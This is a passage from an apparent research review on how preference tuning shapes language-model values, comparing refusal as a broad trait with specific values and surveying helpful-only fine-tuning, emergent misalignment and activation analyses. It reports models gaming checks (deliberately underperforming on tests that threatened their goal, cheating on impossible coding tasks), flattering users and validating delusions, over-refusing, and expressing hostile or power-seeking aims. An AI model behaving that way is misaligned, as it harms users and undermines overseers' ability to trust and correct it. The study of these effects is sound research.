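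In another version, the researchers attached the stock sentence only to answers about requests that contained a particular word, such as "shoot". Compliance with harmless questions containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%, while most other harmless questions were unaffected. *Refuse without Refusal* treats the effect as confined to the chosen word. But compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 42% in all four versions that attached the sentence to some other word. This drop could be chance, since the test used 50 questions per word and a single baseline model. If it's real, what a model learns about refusing can spread to some unrelated requests but not others.

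### How the answer changes what these studies imply

If refusal is like formality, both studies support the broad-trait account. A model trained on pairs in which complying and respecting autonomy always go together would probably learn to comply and give less weight to autonomy, as the models in the benchmark followed formality. A slight excess of compliant answers among the chosen ones could also produce an exaggerated preference for compliance, much as happened with jargon.

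The benchmark doesn't help when the model expresses a value by declining, because nobody can write the swapped option. A model that starts explaining how to get into the neighbour's email has given less weight to her privacy, and a lower privacy score is correct. But a model that had simply stopped refusing would give the same answer, so the score doesn't establish the specific-value account.

According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it, and the two don't always correlate strongly. Training could therefore change when a model refuses without changing its assessment of harm.

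Refusal may be analogous to formality even if it is not a shallow feature, because the two are about equally easy to spot. A reader can often recognize a refusal from its first few words, whereas recognizing non-maleficence takes some interpretation. If models followed style in the benchmark because it was conspicuous, they could learn about refusal before they learn about a subtler value, even when the refusal matters morally. This seems the most plausible way to apply the result to preference tuning, but it is a conjecture about training based on an experiment that involved no training.

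Nobody appears to have published a study that crosses refusal with a value as the Deep Value Benchmark crosses formality with one. *Refuse without Refusal* comes closest, but it separates the wording of a refusal from its reason and never sets refusing against a value. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* trains models on one value at a time, using pairs in which one answer clearly favours that value, but choosing pairs this way doesn't by itself hold refusal constant. The factorial experiment described earlier would cross the two. A simpler first step would be to run the benchmark with refusal in place of formality. In the examples, the user would always prefer an assistant that complies and respects autonomy to one that declines and puts honesty first. The test would then offer a choice between one that declines but respects autonomy and one that complies but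 puts honesty first. This would share the original's limitation that no model is retrained, but it would show whether refusal is as conspicuous to models as style.

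## Training on one value and measuring the others

Several researchers have trained models on preference pairs that all favour one value and then measured changes in other values. If preference tuning mainly changes one general tendency, training on almost any value should shift the same other values. If it teaches particular values, these shifts should depend on which value the pairs favour.

### Forty-nine values, one at a time

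In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Andy Liu and colleagues took 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The values range from giving honest feedback on creative work to leaving out padding. The researchers started with four base models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 8 and 30 billion.

A base model has to learn to follow instructions before DPO is much use, but ordinary SFT would already teach it values. So the researchers sampled 50,000 examples from the SFT data of Tülu 3, had a language model discard every example that touched on any of the 66 values, and trained each base model on 19,748 of the rest.

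The preference pairs came from six public datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Using the labels described earlier, Liu and colleagues counted a pair as relevant to a value if a judge aligned to that value would prefer one answer over the other by a margin of at least 0.5 in probability. They found that 82% of the 334,610 pairs were relevant to at least one value. This gave them enough data to assign 4,000 pairs to each of 49 values without using any pair twice. They then ran DPO once for each of those 49 values on each model, producing 196 tuned models.

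The test uses 11,188 scenarios, about 340 for each value, in which two of the 66 values recommend different actions. In one, a user facing the year's first frost warning demands a plain yes or no on whether to prune some roses, so giving a clear answer conflicts with admitting that it depends. A judge model scores how closely each answer follows a given value, and the average, from 0 to 1, is the tested model's adherence to that value.

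The transfer score compares adherence to a value $v_2$ before training on another value $v_1$, written $a$, with adherence afterwards, written $a'$:

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

The score is the share of the possible change that took place. If adherence rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the gain is 0.3 out of a possible 0.6, so the score is 0.5. If it falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the loss is 0.2 out of a possible 0.4, so the score is −0.5. An earlier version divided both gains and losses by the possible gain, $1-a$, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.65 would have scored −6 instead of −0.32. Small rises near the top still look large, since going from 0.9 to 0.95 also scores 0.5.

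### How much the other values moved

The training worked, with average scores on the trained value between 0.26 and 0.42 across the four models and a second set of runs that used SFT instead of DPO. For Qwen3 8B after DPO, the average was 0.33, and the other values moved by an average of 0.18 in either direction. So training on 4,000 pairs chosen for one value moved the others more than half as much as the value itself.

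Liu and colleagues show the individual scores as heatmaps and don't discuss particular pairs of values in the text, so the argument has to be based on the totals. Adherence to some values falls steeply when the model trains on others. The lowest score in the Qwen3 8B matrix is −0.79, meaning that adherence to one value fell by nearly four-fifths.

As with the value ranking for Olmo 3, the test itself causes part of this opposition, because a gain for one value should normally be a loss for the value it is compared with. If training raises 20 of the 66 values by 0.1 each, the other 46 have to fall by about 0.04 on average, even if they don't conflict with the 20 inside the model. A negative transfer score therefore shows that a value fell relative to others, but more evidence is needed to show that the two values conflict inside the model.

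### What each account predicts for the matrix

If the broad-trait account is right, the matrix of scores should look like a multiplication table. Each training set $i$ has a number $r_i$ for how much less it makes the model refuse, and each tested value $j$ has a number $c_j$ for how much it gains when the model refuses less. Every score should then be roughly the product:

$$G(i,j) \approx r_i\, c_j$$

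A model trained to help with low-risk requests despite a remote chance of misuse, one of the 66 values, should also become more willing to engage with dark themes in fiction and less likely to refuse to enable self-destructive habits. Its preference for neutral terminology in politics should hardly change. Every other training set should produce the same pattern across the tested values, differing only in strength or direction.

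The specific-value account predicts several distinct patterns. Values with related meanings would rise together, and training on honest feedback would have different side effects from training on respect for autonomy. General caution is harder to classify, because it also predicts a single pattern. $c_j$ would then vary with how cautious each value is, even for values that a model can honour without declining anything.

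Liu and colleagues conclude from the trained value moving more than the others that the training was well targeted, but a single tendency would also produce this gap. For example, five values might depend on one tendency to degrees of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with each training set changing the tendency by the matching amount. The change in a value is then its degree of dependence multiplied by the change in the tendency. When the same value is trained and tested, the changes are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2. When the values differ, the changes average 1.3 in size, or 65% as much. The corresponding figure for Qwen3 8B is about 55%.

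The value with a degree of 0 is more informative. If training changed only the tendency to refuse, training on that value would have no effect, even on the value itself. Liu and colleagues say that training consistently moved models towards the target value, and at least 40 of the 49 trained values have definitions that don't mention refusing or declining. That is hard to explain by a change in refusal alone. The models probably learnt something about many particular values, but it is still unclear how much of the change in the *other* values came from a change in refusal.

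### What a control for refusal would involve

Liu and colleagues don't control for refusal, and they don't report how often the starting models refused or whether the tuned models refused more or less. Nine of the 66 value definitions mention refusing or declining. Four favour helping where an overly cautious model might refuse, and five favour declining something, such as help with getting around constitutional limits on power. A change in the refusal rate alone would change the results for those nine values.

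Refusal probably has less influence here than it had in the first test of Olmo 3's values. The researchers dropped any value whose opposite a normal model would refuse to write, which excluded values such as refusing to help with biological weapons. They also found 1,240 user messages that were missing a document or contained stray text because the model writing them had refused. They repaired 952 and dropped the rest. Both steps removed cases where an outright refusal was likely, but neither was meant to control for refusal, and milder refusals remain.

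A re-analysis could begin without any training. Counting the refusals among the chosen and rejected answers in each of the 49 datasets would give an estimate of $r_i$, and calculating each value's refusal score in these scenarios would give an estimate of $c_j$. Standard matrix methods can find the single set of products that best fits the scores. If those products account for most of the variation and match the two estimates, that supports the broad-trait account. If they fit well but don't match the estimates, the models share some other general change.

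The next step would be to recompute every score using only scenarios in which neither action is a refusal and no model refused. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* made a similar comparison and found that the correlation weakened but did not disappear. It would also help to subtract each value's average score across all the training sets. Some values may rise after any DPO, perhaps because the model writes better answers, and this common rise could be mistaken for a general trait. Training another copy of the model on pairs with random labels would show how much of the rise comes from DPO itself.

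None of this would settle what happened to Olmo 3. Its SFT stage had taught it to refuse, so DPO could reduce its refusals. The models in this experiment went through an SFT stage with the value-laden examples removed. About 12% of the remaining examples came from collections built to teach safe behaviour, so the models may have learnt to refuse blatant requests, but nobody has published how often they did. If they seldom refused before preference tuning, they could not learn to refuse much less, and refusal would play a small part in the matrix whatever preference tuning teaches ordinary chat models.

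### Refusal and flattery as side effects

*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* covers fewer values but does measure refusal. Arora, Schluter and colleagues trained eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, some base and some already tuned for chat. They chose 15 values, including two bad ones, deception and violence. For each value, they collected pairs of answers from four public datasets where exactly one answer in the pair expressed the value. If that answer was labelled as rejected, they swapped the labels.

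The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in about 52% of the 212,084 pairs. Although they don't draw attention to it, this should largely cancel out whatever the original labels favoured in general, such as better writing or fewer pointless refusals. Any effect on refusal then has to come mostly from a link between refusing and the value in question.

The researchers asked the models to write about 212 political topics and counted how often each target value appeared. Training alone had little effect on models already tuned for chat. Mistral's chat model expressed the target value in 2.8% of its answers before training and 4.5% after DPO. Instructing the model to express the value, without training, raised the rate to 42.9%, and combining the instruction with training raised it to 48.8%. The instruction alone had no effect on base models, but training raised the Llama base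 model's rate from 1.4% to 8.8%, and adding the instruction raised it to 27.4%.

Some values appeared much more often than others after training. With both training and instruction, and $\beta$ at 0.1, justice appeared in 50% of answers after training on only 3,590 pairs. Curiosity appeared in 14% after 15,758 pairs, and engagement in 2%. The political topics probably account for some of this, since justice is a natural subject for an essay on fascism. The rate for justice was still 50% with $\beta$ at 0.9, which keeps a model much closer to where it started, so the topics and the instruction may account for most of that rate.

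Models trained on one value often expressed related ones. Those trained on creativity expressed innovation, those trained on honesty expressed respect and transparency, and those trained on justice expressed fairness. This seems to fit the specific-value account. But empathy was also among the five most common values in base models for 12 of the 14 other targets, including deception and violence. Arora and colleagues ranked values by how often they appeared, not by how much they increased, so empathy may be what these models express by default.

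Models trained on empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused harmful requests more often. Those trained on deception or violence refused them less often, and those trained on creativity even less. The creativity dataset had 48 times as many pairs as the violence dataset, so its larger effect doesn't necessarily mean that creativity is more dangerous than violence. The drop in refusals after training on creativity fits the earlier finding that pairs about fiction and role-play weaken safeguards.

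Models trained on each of the 15 values became more validating, meaning that they affirmed the user's opinions and feelings more often. They also expressed more empathy. A model trained on honesty both refused more harmful requests and affirmed its users more. If preference tuning changed only one tendency to go along with people, a model that affirmed its users more should have refused less. Pleasing users and complying with them therefore seem to be at least partly separate tendencies.

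The instruction could have produced much of the effect in the chat models, because they took these tests with both the instruction and the training, while the comparison models had neither. Arora and colleagues also tested refusal only on harmful requests, but a general tendency to refuse should also show up on harmless ones, such as the question about killing a Python process. They describe the increase in validation as sycophancy, which goes further than what they measured, because telling someone that her worry is understandable affirms a feeling without flattering her or agreeing with anything false.

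### Tuning on people's own ratings

Traits of this kind can appear even when nobody selects the training pairs to favour a value. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used people's 2023 ratings of chatbot answers from the PRISM collection, which is also the source of the political questions in *Value Drifts*. They tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on everyone's pooled ratings, and also made a version that adapts to each person using that person's ratings. Of the original participants, 530 came back in 2025 and talked to both tuned models, the untuned model and a version personalised only through its prompt, without knowing which was which.

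A judge model rated the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits. The tuned models scored 0.50 higher than the others on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting as a friend and claiming shared experiences) and 0.46 higher on specificity. They scored 0.11 lower on opinionatedness.

These are close to the traits that participants rewarded. With answer length and the other traits held constant, one extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher out of 100, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Opinionatedness made no difference. But participants gave these ratings in 2025, after the training. To show that the model amplified what people had rewarded in 2023, researchers would have to score the original answers in the same way. It's reasonable to guess that participants' tastes were stable, since 92% still agreed with what they had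 written two years earlier about how an AI should behave.

The tuned models' first answers were on average 71 characters longer than the untuned models'. All three of the traits that rose are more common in longer answers, and the comparison doesn't adjust for length, so the added length may explain some of the increase in sycophancy.

Adapting the model to individuals helped only a little. Participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the untuned one, and the personal version 5.8 points above it. Most of the improvement came from what people's ratings have in common. This fits the idea of a general tendency, although here the tendency would be to please rather than to refuse less. The difference may also have been small because the method had to fit each person's preferences into the equivalent of ten tokens added to the prompt, which may be too little to capture anyone's values.

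### How single is single-value data?

A pair selected for one value can also train a model on others. Suppose a user asks whether it's safe to take ibuprofen after two glasses of wine. The chosen answer explains the risk and gives sensible limits, and the rejected one only tells the user to ask a doctor. The pair could be selected for substantive medical guidance, but it also favours caveats that match the actual risk, respect for the user's ability to handle information, and not refusing over unlikely harms, all of which are on Liu and colleagues' list. If a model trains on 4,000 such pairs and then scores higher on caveats, it hasn't generalised from one value to another, because the pairs trained it directly on both.

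A pair could pass the selection threshold for several values, and an algorithm then assigned it to only one of them, preferring the value it was most relevant to. The datasets therefore share no pairs, but pairs in different datasets can still teach the model the same thing.

When two larger models checked the chosen answers in Arora and colleagues' data against the list of 15 values, they found about five values in each answer. That count probably overstates how much the other values affect training, because values that both answers in a pair express equally cancel out in DPO. Human checkers, offered the target value and three others, recognised the target in 77% of cases on average, but in only 38% for empathy. Some of the sets may therefore contain little of the value they are named after.

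The training data seem to affect the matrices. Those from the four models tuned with DPO correlate at 0.89 to 0.93. This could be because different models relate values in similar ways, as Liu and colleagues suggest, or because all four trained on the same pairs and each dataset taught every model the same additional values. The SFT runs used new conversations that a language model wrote for each value, and their matrices correlate less well with the DPO ones, at 0.58 to 0.69. The drop could also have other causes, since SFT imitates answers instead of comparing them and those runs started directly from the base models. Still, stray values in the pairs can't easily explain a correlation of 0.6 with different data and a different method, unless the new conversations mix the same values together.

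The objection affects both accounts. Pairs meant to teach one value can also teach other values or teach the model to refuse less, and the ibuprofen pair does both. If the pairs teach other values, the side effects in the matrix overstate how much training on one value affects the others, and what looks like a general trait could be many small changes learnt separately. If the pairs teach the model to refuse less, some of what looks like learning a value could be that drop in refusal.

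Liu and colleagues already have most of the data they need to test whether the side effects of training on one value come from the training pairs, because their language model labelled every pair for all 66 values. For each dataset, they could average those labels to see how strongly its pairs favour each of the other values, add a count of refusals, and check how well these measures predict the transfer scores. A close match would mean that the side effects come mainly from the pairs. Any transfer that the measures don't predict would be better evidence that models generalise from one value to another.

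Writing new pairs is the more thorough remedy, but it can reintroduce refusal into the data. A May research note on Liu's website describes a smaller experiment with nine constraints on a model's behaviour. The model wrote both answers in each pair, one following the constraint and one ignoring it, so the answers could not differ because of who wrote them. But each prompt set the constraint against something like the user's autonomy, so following the constraint will often mean refusing the user's request.

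## Training directly for compliance or for good conduct

Training a model on a single value reveals a general tendency only through side effects. Researchers have also trained for the general tendency directly, by teaching models to comply with everything or to behave well in general. If a model's values depend on how readily it complies, training it to comply should shift them even in conversations where nobody asks for anything harmful. If its values don't depend on compliance, the model should refuse less and otherwise stay much the same.

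### Models trained to comply with everything

A helpful-only model is trained to comply with every request, even harmful ones. Laboratories use such models to measure dangerous skills, for instance in cybersecurity, that an ordinary chat model would refuse to demonstrate. Omar Khursheed, Baram Sosis and Fabien Roger studied the side effects of this training in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026). They tested five existing helpful-only models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and trained others from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used SFT and reinforcement learning, without preference pairs, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference tuning.

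Some of the models gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile answers to innocent questions. Jinx, a helpful-only version of Qwen3 32B, suggested crimes to users and expressed a wish for world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much more rarely, and those answers usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. The models that Khursheed and colleagues trained themselves also became somewhat misaligned, generally more so as training went on. When the researchers trained models on the same amount of harmless data instead, the models rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment, so further training of a finished model doesn't cause these problems by itself.

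Most of the existing helpful-only models also supported users who expressed delusions, as Olmo 3 did after DPO. Sun, Conmy and Engels suggested that Olmo might have picked up a general trait of helpfulness. The helpful-only models make that explanation more plausible, since they were trained to comply and their training doesn't seem to have involved delusions.

In another test, a user mentions a bereavement or a breakup and then asks an unrelated question. Ordinary chat models almost always expressed sympathy before answering, but many helpful-only models just answered. Arora and colleagues had found that empathy and validation both increased whichever value they trained. Here, models that readily validated delusions expressed sympathy less often, so empathy and validation don't always increase together.

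Although the researchers trained their models only in English, the models also complied with most harmful requests translated into Chinese. The Qwen models refused less often on topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, including when asked in Chinese, although the basic compliance training had not covered those topics.

### Leftover refusals and regret

Other results suggest that the training changed the models' behavior without replacing the values behind it. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused some harmful requests. After complying with others, it often expressed regret when the user asked about its answer, and so did Jinx. The models that Khursheed and colleagues trained for compliance expressed regret very often in the same situation.

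Regret is weak evidence by itself, because asking about a harmful answer suggests that something was wrong with the answer, and ordinary chat training teaches models to apologise. But the models also still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally. In the retrained Qwen models, activations linked to guilt were stronger while the models answered a harmful question than while they answered a harmless version of it, though generally weaker than activations linked to calm.

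When a model helps with a harmful plan and then disowns its answer, its value still affects how it judges the answer but no longer affects the answer itself. That looks like a change in one kind of response, with the value intact elsewhere. The loss of sympathy is harder to explain this way, because that test involved no requests a model would refuse. But a system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation) that emphasised compassion partly restored the sympathy, so the models had lost the tendency to show sympathy by default more than the ability to show it.

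System prompts did less to restore refusals. Most of the existing helpful-only models kept helping with harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. A model that had learnt to obey instructions would have refused. These models had apparently learnt not to refuse, which is a narrower tendency than obedience and can conflict with it.

### Compliance with a stated character

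Khursheed and colleagues then wrote a "constitution" describing a helpful-only character and added questions and answers about it to the training data. In one version they also trained on synthetic documents based on the constitution. The resulting models still complied with harmful requests at a high rate, but they were less misaligned, expressed less regret and were more willing to refuse when a system prompt told them to.

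So two models can comply about equally often and differ in much else, which contradicts the strictest form of the broad-trait account, where a given drop in refusals brings a given change in values. A weaker form, where compliance training changes other values by default, could still be true, because the extra training may have counteracted that change. The constitution and the questions about it described many of the desired behaviours, and the researchers say that such behaviours had to be specified because they did not follow from any simple training signal. The default effect matters most to a developer who tunes a model on ordinary pairs, without this extra training.

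The extra training did not remove every side effect. The models still often validated delusions, despite training meant to prevent it. Models trained on the synthetic documents also deliberately underperformed more often on arithmetic tests where a high score threatened their assigned goal.

### Narrow training with wide effects

Training on one narrow task can also change how a model behaves outside that task, even when the task has nothing to do with refusing. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model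 gave none. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

The 20% figure comes from eight selected questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate in the original experiments was 6% on a wider set of 48 questions.

Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. The contrast did not appear in a smaller model. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the two versions, insecure code led to misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases and the educational version in 4.5% to 8.0%.

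Betley and colleagues also compared their insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests but gave misaligned answers to innocent questions. The compliance-trained models helped with harmful requests but did not become broadly misaligned in the same way. If one tendency controlled both refusal and general good conduct, each kind of training should have changed both.

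The helpful-only study weakens half of that contrast, since its compliance-trained models did become somewhat misaligned. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on what the compliant answers are like. Khursheed and colleagues found large differences in misalignment between existing helpful-only models, and in their own training the amount varied with the source of the compliant answers. A commenter on their post reports that, in a week of informal experiments, plain, neutral compliance caused much less misalignment than eager or obedient compliance. If that holds up, much of the misalignment comes from the manner of the answers, which a count of refusals doesn't measure.

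Emergent misalignment has mostly been found with SFT. According to OpenAI, it also appears when reinforcement learning rewards a reasoning model for giving wrong information or writing vulnerable code, most strongly in a helpful-only version of the model. The closest result with preference pairs is the DPO run on buggy code described earlier, after which some of Olmo 3's safety-related values fell. That change was far milder than praise for dictators, but it was puzzling in the same way, because training on bad code affected answers about people.

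### Why the broad lesson may be easier to learn

A popular explanation is that the model already represents kinds of speaker, including malicious ones, because it learnt to predict text by all sorts of people. Strengthening an existing "malicious speaker" pattern would help it fit the insecure code, and because that pattern influences answers on every subject, misalignment would spread. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared models' internal features before and after fine-tuning and found that a feature they call a "toxic persona" most strongly controlled this misalignment.

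In the two-feature example, training relied mostly on the feature that the model already represented strongly. This suggests why training might change a model's behavior broadly. Learning a rule such as "write insecure code, but only when asked for code, and behave normally otherwise" may require a larger change to the model than learning to "be the kind of assistant who does harm". Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, credit Soligo and colleagues with the related argument that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

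In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrower solution by varying the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and left the model better aligned on other subjects. We would expect this if the narrow solution is hard to reach, but a search over schedules can't show that it doesn't exist.

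Nadaf tested whether the pattern exists before fine-tuning. He gave a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned the same answer twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and recorded how the activations differed. The differences overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects, including code. Blocking this shared pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared pattern to the original model caused as many as 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned. The shared pattern therefore helps cause misaligned answers, at least in this model. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have learnt the task without also becoming misaligned more widely.

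### Misalignment that fades with distance

Li and colleagues argue that the spread is ordinary generalisation and that no evil persona is needed to explain it. They trained models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, then tested them on 822 user prompts. For each prompt, they measured how far its activations in the original model were from the average activations for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Before training, the correlation was −0.07.

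This agrees with Im and Li's equation for DPO. It also supports a version of the third possibility raised at the start, that a model learns how to respond to prompts like those in training. The effect of training would then weaken gradually as prompts became less similar to the training data, and broad misalignment would be the weaker effect on the least similar prompts. But part of the correlation could have another cause, because in three of the four datasets the prompts most similar to the training data were also the most open-ended, which gave the model more room to answer badly. The insecure-code dataset did not have this problem.

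The format of the training data matters as well as its subject, and models gave more misaligned answers when the questions resembled that format. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content either as advice or as code. On the usual questions, which resemble requests for advice, models trained on the code version were on average about half as misaligned as those trained on the advice version. Betley and colleagues had already found that models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the questions asked for a reply in code.

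To argue against the persona explanation, Li and colleagues also compared trained models with models that were only prompted to be evil. They report that distance had no consistent effect on the prompted models, with an average correlation of −0.08. But that average combines very different results, from +0.69 in Gemma to −0.66 in Olmo, and the Olmo correlation is as strong as the one for Olmo after training. So in at least one model, a prompted evil persona and emergent misalignment weaken with distance in much the same way.

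Some published results may be accidents of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in answer length explained most of an apparent effect in which a few aligned examples realigned misaligned models almost at once. When the researchers held length constant, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Wang and colleagues' finding that a few hundred harmless examples restore alignment therefore calls for some caution, although their experiment may not share the flaw.

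### Rewarding good conduct

If bad conduct in one area can spread, good conduct might too. Researchers at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 15 desirable traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model create realistic conversations to test them in 12 fields, from health to creative writing. Each conversation came with criteria for grading the answer. They then trained one model with reinforcement learning, using these conversations as 5% of the data. They trained a baseline model with the same amount of compute on standard data alone, so extra training can't explain the difference between the two models.

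The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations (83%), and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In one example, a user who is stopping a benzodiazepine that week without a doctor asks only for calming films. The baseline model listed some. The trait-trained model warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and urged the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist about tapering, but still suggested films.

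Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model did not improve significantly over the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore depended on which conduct the training rewarded.

Refusals also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% across the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts where neither model refused. The trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a 0-to-1 scale. The table shows some of the results.

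| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait-trained | Change in score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 7.0% | 40.0% | +0.126 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% | +0.078 |
| Deceptive use of tools | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |

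The average gain is 0.20 on the seven evaluations that measure the trained traits and 0.06 on the other 13. For scheming and for deception in written reasoning, the improvement disappears when refusals are excluded, so more frequent refusal may account for much of it. On the coding tasks, the model cheated less while also refusing less, so a change in refusal can't explain the improvement. The refusal-free test of Olmo 3's values had a similar result.

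### One trait or many values moving together

The improvements in the OpenAI result spread widely, but the training data covered 15 traits from the start. Training on truthfulness could have improved the deception scores while training on caution separately improved the medical ones. A second experiment confined the training to health conversations, and the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This shows that training in one field can carry over to others, but the health conversations could still have rewarded honesty, caution and fairness separately, so several values may have spread at once. The missing experiment would reward a single trait, such as truthfulness, and measure the other 14.

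Emergent misalignment is better evidence for something shared, since training a model in one bad habit affects many kinds of conduct. But a single trait should give every model the same profile of bad behaviour, like the rows of the multiplication table in the previous section. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* by fine-tuning eight open models on 13 datasets and scoring eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often had very different profiles. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

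Studies of model activations disagree about how much misaligned models have in common, and differences in training data may explain why. Nadaf found that three models trained separately on bad advice shared a direction (a pattern in the activations), with a similarity of 0.90. Li and colleagues also found similar directions in models trained on advice, but in Olmo 3.1 32B the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing its own direction lowered it to 1.3%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports partial sharing, with three common locations where one model's activations could partly replace another's. Several overlapping tendencies, each tied to a kind of training data, would fit these findings better than one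 tendency towards evil.

Jagadeesh and colleagues found something similar by comparing finished models. Across 13 OpenAI models, the average correlation between 33 alignment evaluations was only 0.107. The best single common factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. Some of the remaining variation is presumably noise, and 13 models from one company are a small sample. There seems to be a common factor, but it leaves most of the differences in conduct between these models unexplained.

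## What the model's internal representations show

If two values rise and fall together in a model's answers, the model may also represent them in similar ways. Researchers can check this by comparing the activations that go with each value, even before preference tuning begins. If most values have nearly the same pattern, training on one could easily change the others, whereas different patterns would leave more room to teach the values separately.

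### A direction for each value

To find a direction for respecting intellectual property, researchers need answers that favour the value, such as one that summarises a textbook chapter and suggests the library, and answers that oppose it, such as one that reproduces the chapter. They run the answers through the model, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other:

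$$v_k = \frac{1}{|F_k|}\sum_{(p,r)\in F_k}\bar a(p,r)\;-\;\frac{1}{|O_k|}\sum_{(p,r)\in O_k}\bar a(p,r)$$

Here $F_k$ is the set of prompt-answer pairs that favour value $k$, $O_k$ is the set that oppose it, and $\bar a(p,r)$ is the average activation over an answer, as in Goodfire's attribution score. What the two sets share cancels out, so the direction contains every consistent difference between them, including differences unrelated to value $k$. For example, if the answers that respect copyright are also more formal, the direction includes formality.

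*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* took these answers from the values test. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, each base model was told to favour or oppose a value and wrote its own answers, up to 1,000 per value.

### What the directions have in common

Sun, Conmy and Engels found that the directions for different values share a large common part. They used principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which the directions vary most, then the perpendicular axis that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component, which they call "safe vs. non-safe", separates values with high refusal scores from values with low ones. The second runs from emotion to logic. Llama 8B and Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint gave similar results.

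In the refusal-free test, these two components covered less of the variation, so refusals among the original example answers probably explain part of the pattern. The second component is harder to connect with refusing, because a model can favour logic over emotion, or the reverse, while helping with every request. So even the study that puts more weight on a shared factor finds at least two ways in which values differ inside the model.

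They also placed three emergent-misalignment datasets of bad financial, medical and sporting advice on this two-dimensional map. All three pointed in essentially the same direction, and the three Llama models trained on them had similar value rankings.

A two-dimensional map can exaggerate this kind of agreement. Suppose each dataset had one unit along the safe–non-safe component and three units along a direction of its own. The datasets would coincide on the map, but the cosine similarity between any two would be only 0.1. The similar value rankings are better evidence, because they come from what the trained models wrote. Still, all three datasets consist of advice, and in the earlier comparison in Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had almost no similarity.

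### Predicting value changes from the training data

Sun, Conmy and Engels then tried to predict how training would change a model's values, using only the dataset and the model before training. For DPO, they averaged the difference between chosen and rejected answers over all $N$ pairs, and projected the result onto each value direction:

$$\text{prediction}_k = \frac{\bar d \cdot v_k}{\|v_k\|}, \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\bar a(p_i, r_i^{+}) - \bar a(p_i, r_i^{-})\big]$$

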